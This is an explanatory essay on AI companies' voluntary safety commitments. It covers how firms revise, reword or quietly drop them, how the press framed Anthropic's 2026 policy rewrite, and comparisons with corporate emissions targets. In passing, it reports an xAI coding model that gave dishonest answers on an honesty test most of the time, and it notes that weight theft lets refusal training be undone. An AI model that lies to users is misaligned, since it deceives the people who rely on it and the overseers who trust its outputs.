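# How press coverage of revised AI safety commitments affects whether companies keep, change or quietly drop them

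## AI safety commitments and the ways a company can change them

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety, when no law requires this of it. Companies have promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and to guard them against theft. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published commitments of this kind since 2023. They have also revised them, sometimes explaining the change publicly and sometimes leaving outsiders to discover it. A company that goes back on a voluntary commitment faces no fine, but it risks its reputation, and much of that risk depends on how journalists and other critics report the change. It is unclear whether harsh coverage makes companies keep their commitments or leads them to promise less next time.

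### What a frontier safety framework contains

The most detailed commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. Twelve companies had a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

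Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later joined Anthropic, gave an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

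The "if" half is a capability threshold. Developers cannot test the one in this example directly, because amateurs would have to make and release a real weapon. They use easier substitutes, such as biology questions or laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, and they can leave a margin by acting when the results suggest that the threshold is near. The "then" half covers the required safeguards. Karnofsky's longer version of the example requires that the released model withstand determined attempts to extract the dangerous advice, and that thieves be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards has to wait, which may mean delaying a release or pausing development.

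Frameworks also address who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who sees the evidence and how staff can report a violation. Anthropic, for instance, has a Responsible Scaling Officer and an anonymous channel for reporting noncompliance. METR found that all twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, accountability measures and provisions for updating, but only nine include capability thresholds and only eight include conditions for halting development.

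Some jurisdictions, including California, now require large developers to publish a framework, so the line between a pledge and a legal duty is less clear than it was. Anthropic therefore keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover the legal requirements, while the RSP remains its voluntary policy.

### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks, protect model weights, and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems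 can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

These commitments contained few "if-then" conditions. Ee and O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to test their models without explaining how the results would affect the decision to release them.

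Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider the risk intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories acknowledged that their approaches might change as the science did, and promised to tell the public when this happened and why.

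No one was assigned to check whether companies kept their White House pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen signatories on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security.

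### What a company can do with a commitment that has become costly

A company can keep a commitment even when the promised safeguard turns out to be much more burdensome than expected, or when a rival without the safeguard is about to pull ahead. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter protections that its RSP reserved for such models, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that this work drew in busy people from many parts of the company who had other priorities.

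A company can revise a commitment openly by announcing and explaining the change. Anthropic maintains a public page with dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, notes on what changed and, for several versions, a redline, a copy that marks the altered passages. The October 2024 entry lists the company's lapses under the old version, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. In the same document, the company extended the testing interval to six months.

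Rewording is less conspicuous, because the promise stays in the document while the company makes it vaguer or adds exceptions. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic broadened an escape clause in its RSP. Originally, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The new wording is arguably clearer, but it covers far more situations. Other companies chose soft wording from the start. xAI describes its framework as containing procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see how anyone could show that it had broken such a commitment.

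In a quiet drop, a company removes a commitment or lets it lapse without announcing the change. The next version of the document omits the commitment, and the public learns of this only if someone compares the two versions.

Finally, a company can break a commitment without changing its text or saying anything. The Seoul pledges are probably an example. Twenty companies had signed by February 2025, and ten months later METR listed twelve frameworks, plus similar documents from firms such as IBM and Samsung. The remaining signatories had not withdrawn their promise to publish, but the deadline had passed.

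A company can also choose not to make a commitment in the first place. Critics then have no earlier promise that they can accuse it of breaking, and the company may still do the safety work in private. Companies in other industries do something similar, called greenhushing, when they deliberately keep quiet about their environmental goals.

### Broken commitments and amended ones

All twelve companies in METR's comparison said in their frameworks that the contents would or might change, but their procedures differ a good deal. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text before it takes effect. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document" and has an internal safety group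 review proposed changes. Microsoft commits to publishing updates "where appropriate".

A company breaks a commitment when it acts against the text in force at the time. If it first changes the text through its own stated procedure and then acts, it has revised the commitment, whatever the size of the change or the motive. Invoking an escape clause is a separate case, because the company departs from its usual safeguards without changing the text.

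Many critics find the test too generous. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP, in February 2026, one commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another had expected only adjustments of detail, and thought that removing the if-then core broke a promise people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky held that he had always regarded the original policy as a first attempt, and that Anthropic had always had the right to revise it. But he also accepted that the policy had been easy to read as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The dispute seems to arise mainly because a company can follow its amendment clause and still disappoint expectations that it encouraged.

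### One revision, two frames

Which of these descriptions reaches the public depends on framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can contain a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, or only some of these. Omission matters as much as emphasis. Entman illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22% when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Entman added that a frame may not affect readers, because they bring their own beliefs to the text.

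In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before reaching it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having defined ASL-4 in the form it had promised.

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) presented this as an abandoned promise, saying the company had released a risky model without meeting a condition it had set for itself. He blamed a system in which companies police themselves under growing competitive pressure, and he wanted them at least to flag such changes clearly. Anthropic's spokesperson described the same events as a policy update. The spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that the company had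 "a defined process" for making updates. In its notes on that revision, Anthropic had already named the need for more flexibility as one lesson of the first year. On this view, the problem was that the early policy was rather rigid, and the revision fixed it.

Lovely's account and Anthropic's reply were both incomplete. Lovely had to amend his article to say that a redline on Anthropic's website discussed the change. The main list of versions did not mention it, so "quietly" was only partly accurate. Anthropic correctly told him that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to them, and these were still missing.

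### Two predictions about harsh coverage

If stories like Lovely's do affect companies, people who follow the subject have reason to expect two opposite results.

One prediction is that harsh coverage keeps commitments in place by making them harder to abandon. Karnofsky reasoned along these lines in 2023. He thought a framework did not have to be ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had itself linked to safety, and would work to avoid that. Williams and Freund similarly argue that while Anthropic's promise to pause was in force, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. There is some evidence that pledges can change what a company does. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without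 something like the RSP. However, this is an insider's judgement, and most of the pressure he describes came from colleagues who had to carry out a policy, without journalists being involved.

The other prediction is that harsh coverage leads companies to promise less. Karnofsky's comments are evidence for this too. He was frustrated that so many people saw any loosening of the RSP as dishonourable, and wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if he had seen future changes that way. He also worries more generally about people being afraid to admit mistakes. He was talking about critics in general rather than the press, and he had led the revision they were criticising, so he may partly be defending himself. Still, a company that expects the same headline for an honest correction as for a betrayal has good reason to write its next pledge loosely, or not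 to write one.

The two predictions can both be true. Press coverage might deter a company from weakening promises it has already published and also make it more cautious about new ones. The company could then keep its existing framework but write a vaguer successor.

Press coverage may also affect different companies differently. A developer that recruits staff and wins customers on its reputation for safety has a lot to lose from a story about a broken promise, so it may keep even an expensive one. A developer with no such reputation loses little, and a company that has not yet published a framework can learn from its rivals' bad press before it does. Wang and colleagues' scores ranged from 13% to 83% on identical promises, which suggests that companies differ widely in how seriously they take their commitments, or at least in how much they are willing to disclose. A reporter can prove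 that a company missed a deadline only if the company named one, so the developers with the most specific commitments are also the easiest to catch breaking them.

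## Which changes get noticed

Press coverage can deter a company from dropping a promise only if the company thinks someone might notice. There is no good estimate of how often outsiders notice when an AI company drops one, because that would require a full list of changes, including the ones everybody missed. Climate researchers have something close to such a list for corporate emissions targets, and it suggests journalists miss almost all of the changes.

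### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets came from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a nonprofit that surveys companies about their environmental record every year. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. Together the companies directly emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, roughly 5% of the world's total.

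Each target's category depended on what the company had last told CDP about it. A target counted as achieved if the company reported 100% progress or marked it as achieved. It counted as failed if the company still reported on it in the 2021 survey, which covered 2020, and had not reached it. It counted as disappeared if the company last reported on it before 2021 and it was still unfinished. For example, a company might announce a 2020 target in 2016, report its progress for two years and then never mention it to CDP again.

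A company with several targets counted as failed if it had failed any of them, and as disappeared only if it had neither achieved nor failed any. By these definitions, 633 companies (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed and 320 (31%) disappeared. The analysis excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP's survey altogether, so the 320 do not include them.

Some targets disappear because the company has moved on to a more ambitious one, so a missing target does not always hide a failure. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* gives the example of Finnair, which announced in 2017 that it would lower its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, the airline's financial statements did not mention the target, but Finnair had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

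Still, most of the targets that disappeared would probably have been missed. Jiang and colleagues could work out the outcome for 117 of the companies from their reported emissions, and 63% of these would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 companies, about 200 failures would have gone unreported, more than twice the 88 that companies reported. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

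### What the press reported

The researchers searched two business news databases for headlines about the outcomes. They found stories about 48 of the companies that had achieved their targets and three of the 88 that had failed: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. They found none about targets that had disappeared.

All three companies had admitted the failure themselves. Sustainability reports could be found for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and 26 of these acknowledged the miss. Only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed", while the other ten left readers to compare the target with the result. FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan were all among the 16. If journalists had picked three of the 88 companies at random, the chance of all three being in that group would have been about one in 200, so they were probably relying on what companies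 told them. Coverage of successes also followed company announcements. Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting their targets and all twelve got coverage, but no company issued a press release about missing one.

The search covered only headlines, so it would have missed a story that mentioned a failed target further down. It also stopped at the end of 2021, less than three months after CDP gave investors the 2020 results. The finding on disappeared targets is the least secure. The search terms for failure included "fail", "miss" and "short of" but not "drop" or "scrap", and the search excluded headlines that named a future year such as 2030. It could easily have missed a story about a company swapping its 2020 goal for a 2030 one. But a better search would have to find a great many such stories to change the overall result.

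### What failure cost

Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty, on average, when these companies missed a target. They looked at share prices in the days around the news, and compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them on shareholder proposals about the environment, the tone of environmental news coverage and scores from two ratings providers. The one exception was that MSCI, one of the two providers, gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed an unambitious target. The researchers also tested whether observers had made allowances for the pandemic or for ambitious targets, or had already reacted to earlier progress reports, but none of these explained the result.

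After companies announced a target, on the other hand, their media sentiment and environmental scores improved, and the announcements got more coverage than the outcomes did. A company could therefore get most of the credit when it announced a target, with little risk when the target came due.

Investors seem to have been less impressed. The first study found no share price reaction to announcements, but it covered only 90 companies. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), by the same three researchers, covered 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The fall was larger for companies with a credible record, such as those that paid for outside checks of their emissions data, apparently because investors believed these companies would really spend the money needed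 to meet their targets.

Shares fell at two of the three companies whose failures reached the press. Between the day before the article and ten days after it, Kraft Heinz lost about 5.8% and FedEx about 4.2% relative to the return expected from market movements. Both received shareholder proposals about the environment in the following year. These are only two cases, and other news could have moved either price in that time. A missed emissions target alone is unlikely to have lowered Kraft Heinz's value by that much. But if publicity did contribute, it hurt companies that had been honest about their failures.

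The paper warns that the public might punish candid companies more than "those sweeping their failure under the rug". It also points out that candour can help other companies. No one can learn from a target that disappears without explanation, but after FedEx explained that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, several trade publications took up the problem.

Other results in the study fit the prediction that press scrutiny makes companies more likely to keep their promises. Targets failed or disappeared less often in countries with a freer press. Companies whose emissions had received more media coverage than the median were also more likely to achieve their targets and less likely to let them disappear.

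However, disappearances were more common in countries that had mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. The paper suggests that companies there felt more pressure to succeed, so quietly dropping a target was less damaging than openly missing it. This fits the opposite prediction. The paper also suggests that companies in countries without such rules may have been reporting successes they had not achieved.

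None of these comparisons can show cause and effect. Countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, and companies that journalists often write about are probably larger and better staffed than those they ignore. Both patterns may also be real, because legal pressure and press attention may work differently. A law can require a company to publish its emissions without requiring it to explain what happened to an old target, while a reporter who remembers the target can ask about it.

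### Quiet changes by AI companies

No one keeps a record like CDP's of AI companies' promises. The known cases come from reporters and from a few watchdog groups that compare what companies said with what they did. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), one of the most active of these groups, reported on whether the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments had kept them and concluded that AI companies had fallen short.

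The best-known deletion happened in the same month. Google had published a set of AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Department of Defense. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. On 4 February 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported, based on screenshots of the old page, that Google had removed this promise. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* reported that Bloomberg was the first to spot the change and that the passage had still been there the week before. The deletion therefore went unnoticed for about a week at most, and perhaps for only a few hours. GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for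 Weapons Development, Surveillance* found the old text in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive where anyone could check it.

Google did publish a blog post the same day, with a section headed "Updating AI Principles". But Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, noted that the post did not highlight the deletion, which was the part of the revision that people would object to. When reporters asked about it, the company sent them the post, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The story was widely reported by the next morning, including in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), but Google had already made the change.

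A month later, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, a page meant to show how it was meeting its voluntary promises. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the discovery on 6 March but did not say when Anthropic had removed them, so it is unclear how long the removal went unnoticed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to The Midas Project's posts that this was not "a change in substance", that Anthropic still followed the commitments and that it was "working on a fix".

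Anthropic restored the White House commitments to the hub, and the version last updated on 28 August 2025 lists them fourth of eight items. By July 2026, Anthropic was also linking to archived copies of the page for each half-year, which makes any later deletion easier to prove. The criticism probably prompted the restoration, since Clark promised it in direct reply, but there is less reason to think it prompted the archive. This was also an easy case, because Anthropic had not withdrawn the promise itself and only had to put back its own record of it.

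xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had more work to do. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed the deadline, and The Midas Project pointed this out in time for Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, to report it on 14 May. In July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing documentation. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. Outsiders had noticed the lapse within four days, so if bad publicity had any effect on xAI, it was a slow one.

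Gallagher writes for The Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI promised in its new framework not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control may be greater with such models because they are used to carry out tasks on their own. Whoever is right, critics could spot the mismatch at once because xAI had committed to a specific number.

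A missing test is harder to spot when the promise leaves room for judgement. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a well-known reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its test results. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, and that people had used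 it for seven days without a published evaluation. The inference is plausible, but it comes from a group that campaigns on the issue.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. In Gallagher's reading, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Other critics disagreed about the ambiguity, but they could debate it because OpenAI had raised the problem in its own report, much as FedEx had done with its missed target.

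### Tracking edits automatically

Software can now do much of the slow work of comparing web pages. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, but it mainly covers how these companies regulate the use of their products, not their safety frameworks. ConductAtlas, which offers free alerts about policy changes, tracks at least one safety page. Its *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) records that on 24 May 2026 OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback. The software detected the change the day it took effect.

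ConductAtlas rated the edit as low in severity and neutral in direction. That may well be right, since the remaining text still mentioned internal evaluations and real-world feedback. Tracking software can find a deleted sentence within hours, but a person still has to decide whether the deletion matters, and an editor has to think it worth a story. The press covered only three of the 88 failed emissions targets, although CDP had all of them on file.

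Researchers can also look for changes by testing the models themselves. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that tests models on more than 400 social issues and records over time which topics they refuse to write about. They used it on models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced. This could expose a quiet change even if the company never edited its published text. But it works only for promises that affect a model's answers, so it would not detect a company relaxing the security around its model weights.

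Tools like these raise the chance that outsiders notice a change the company did not announce, and a legal duty to give notice of changes would raise it further. For now, the tools mainly cover published text and model behaviour, but much of what companies promise concerns neither.

### The cases that nobody finds

Outsiders caught several of these changes within days, but that doesn't show they usually catch changes so quickly. A change that nobody spots in the first week or two may never come to light, and so never appear on a list like this one. The known delays would look short even if most quiet changes stayed hidden.

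The emissions targets show how large the distortion can be. Companies in the news accounted for 48 successes and three failures, a success rate of 94%. The rate was 88% among all companies that reported an outcome to CDP, and 61% when the disappeared companies were included.

The AI cases are a skewed sample in other ways too. Nearly all involve a public web page, a fixed date or a published test score at a closely watched company. If a company cut its safety testing from six weeks to two without having promised a particular length, outsiders would have no commitment to compare the change with. Some of the smaller companies that signed the Seoul commitments could probably abandon them without anyone writing about it. Anthropic makes its changes easy to find by publishing dated versions of its policy and marking many of the edits, so a simple count of known changes could make it look less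 reliable than a competitor that keeps no public record.

This makes it hard to tell from known cases whether harsh coverage works. Suppose journalists became much tougher on AI companies and the number of reported quiet drops then fell by half. The list of known cases would look the same whether companies were keeping more of their promises or had become better at hiding the ones they dropped.

A better method is to list every commitment in force on a given date and check each one later, whether or not anyone has complained. Jiang and her colleagues used this method to find 320 targets that had disappeared without making headlines. Wang and colleagues used thirty indicators to score the White House commitments. Repeating that scoring at intervals could also reveal dropped commitments, although the scores depend on what companies choose to publish.

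Even a good list is little help to journalists who cannot see it. Columbia News Service reports that the researchers' data agreement with CDP bars them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has also removed a search function that gave the public access to a small number of company responses. A reporter who wanted to ask the 320 companies what had happened to their targets would first have to identify the companies.

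## How the press reported announced revisions

When a company announces a change to its commitments, the dispute is over how to describe it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with a blog post giving its reasons. Most headlines reported that the company had dropped or weakened a safety pledge, while Anthropic described the new version as more realistic and more transparent. The policy's text partly supports both descriptions, but each leaves out a good deal.

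### What Anthropic took out

The headlines were about Anthropic's promise to pause. In 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quoted that sentence in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

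Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For example, the 2025 text required any model that could dramatically speed up AI development to have at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights. In version 3.0, that level of security is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to complete ambitious security research projects, monitor its internal AI development closely and publish what it finds.

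Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers kept going, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, which might leave the world less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

A conditional promise to delay remains in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it cannot yet make that argument but has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can. These conditions may rarely apply, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to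 tell whether they do.

The old promise also had an escape clause, in a footnote, that applied if rivals were less careful. Williams and Freund conclude that this clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. In their account, the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Now it starts lower and will add protections if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

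The rewrite also changed when Anthropic publishes amendments. The company had previously promised to publish a new text before it took effect. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and it lets the company publish future changes on the day they take effect.

### What Anthropic put in

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, the company explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a model is dangerous in absolute terms, Anthropic must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by rivals' models. When that comparison with rivals is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

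Anthropic also has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken goals just because it is failing to meet them.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company said in its announcement that its current models did not yet require a review, though it was running pilots.

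Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because of the pause. After studying it more closely, they became more positive and thought the reports and the Roadmap added significant value, although Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Reporters writing on the day of the announcement had less time to reconsider their first reactions.

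### The headlines

Anthropic gave TIME the story as an exclusive but still got an unfavorable headline, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The article went online at 3 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the announcement, and its first sentence attributed the news to company officials.

Bloomberg also used "drops" in the headline of Purnell's story, *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. CNN used the harsher "ditches" for Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, as did PC Gamer. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* and The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments* were milder. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) was milder still, as was Semafor's headline, which used "eases". The most neutral was CBC News' *Anthropic,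 the AI company with a safety-first reputation, is changing a core guardrail*.

The table compares seven of the stories that followed TIME's. It is an illustration, not a content analysis, which would require selecting stories by a fixed rule and having several people classify each one independently.

| Story | Headline verb | Cause given | Where the additions appear | Who is quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
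| Purnell (Bloomberg) | drops | Competition and the pursuit of profit | Nowhere | Anthropic's post and spokeswoman; a departing researcher's letter |
| Duffy and Eadicicco (CNN, updated version) | ditches | Competition; a source denies a link to the Pentagon | Regular reports in paragraph 12, Roadmap in paragraph 13 | Anthropic's post and spokesperson; its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan |
| PC Gamer | ditches | Competition | Paragraph 5 | Anthropic's documents; Kaplan |
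| Engadget | weakens | Competition, with hints at Pentagon pressure and a rising valuation | Paragraph 6 | Anthropic's documents; Kaplan; Chris Painter of METR; a defence official |
| Gizmodo | rolls back | Competition, with suspicion about the Pentagon | Paragraph 4 | Anthropic's post; Kaplan |
| Semafor | eases | Competition | Nowhere by name; "more flexible responses" | Kaplan, unnamed; a board member |
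| Shapero | narrows | No industry consensus on risks; competition | Public goals in paragraph 5; no Risk Reports | Anthropic's documents |

The stories differed less than their headlines. Semafor wrote "eases" in its headline and "dropped" in its first line. Shapero wrote of "narrowing" in the opening sentence but reported in the same sentence that Anthropic was removing its commitment to halt development. Someone who read only the headlines might have thought the outlets disagreed about what had happened.

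The outlets mostly chose the severe verbs themselves, and very little of the harshness came from outside critics. Painter was the only independent AI safety expert whose view of the revision appeared in any of the seven stories, and Engadget took his comments from TIME. He liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried that, without fixed limits, the company could gradually accept more and more danger. Purnell quoted a letter from Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had announced his departure earlier that month, but Sharma wrote it before the company announced the revision and did not respond when asked about the new policy.

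### The reasons reporters gave

In its blog post, Anthropic described several problems that together had made the old policy hard to keep, including tests that often gave no clear answer. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

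Anthropic also pointed to slow government action on safety and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

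None of the seven stories mentioned the trouble with the tests. Nearly all of them gave competition as the main explanation, which Anthropic had encouraged. Five repeated Kaplan's remark to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The exclusive spread at least the most quotable part of the company's preferred explanation, but it did not soften the headlines.

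Some reporters stretched that explanation. CNN wrote that Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" by encouraging rivals to adopt similar ones, and that the company now suggested this had not happened. Gizmodo reported that other companies had not adopted comparable restraints. But in its blog post, Anthropic had counted the policy's influence on rivals as a success, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The disappointments it listed were that its thresholds had not created a consensus about risk and that government had moved slowly. The misreading is understandable given Kaplan's remark, but it oversimplified Anthropic's argument.

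Purnell went beyond competition as an explanation and presented the revision as part of a turn towards "profit and success" among AI startups. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing for stock market listings and that Anthropic had recently been valued at $380 billion. A commercial motive is plausible, since a pause would have been very expensive, but the story's only evidence for it is the timing. According to CNN, Kaplan suggested that the change had more to do with safety than competition.

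### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day of the announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to relax the limits on military use of its models, or the company could lose a $200 million contract. The limits covered mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. They came from Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from the RSP.

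Several outlets connected Anthropic's revision to its dispute with the Pentagon. Engadget put "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign" in its headline and noted that neither Anthropic nor TIME had mentioned the dispute. Fortune (2026) included the revision in a story about Hegseth and described the company as "slowly unraveling its strict commitment to safety". Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal the two were unrelated, then added that it was hard not to see a connection.

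CNN's story changed as its reporters learned more. In an early version, preserved as CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), they wrote that it was "not clear" whether the revision was related to Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The updated version cites a source who called it "separate and unrelated". It also includes a statement from Anthropic calling the new policy its strongest yet on public accountability and transparency. The statement mentions the regular reports, which the early version had left out. The headline still placed the revision "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon", which was accurate about the timing but suggested a link that the source denied in the fifth paragraph.

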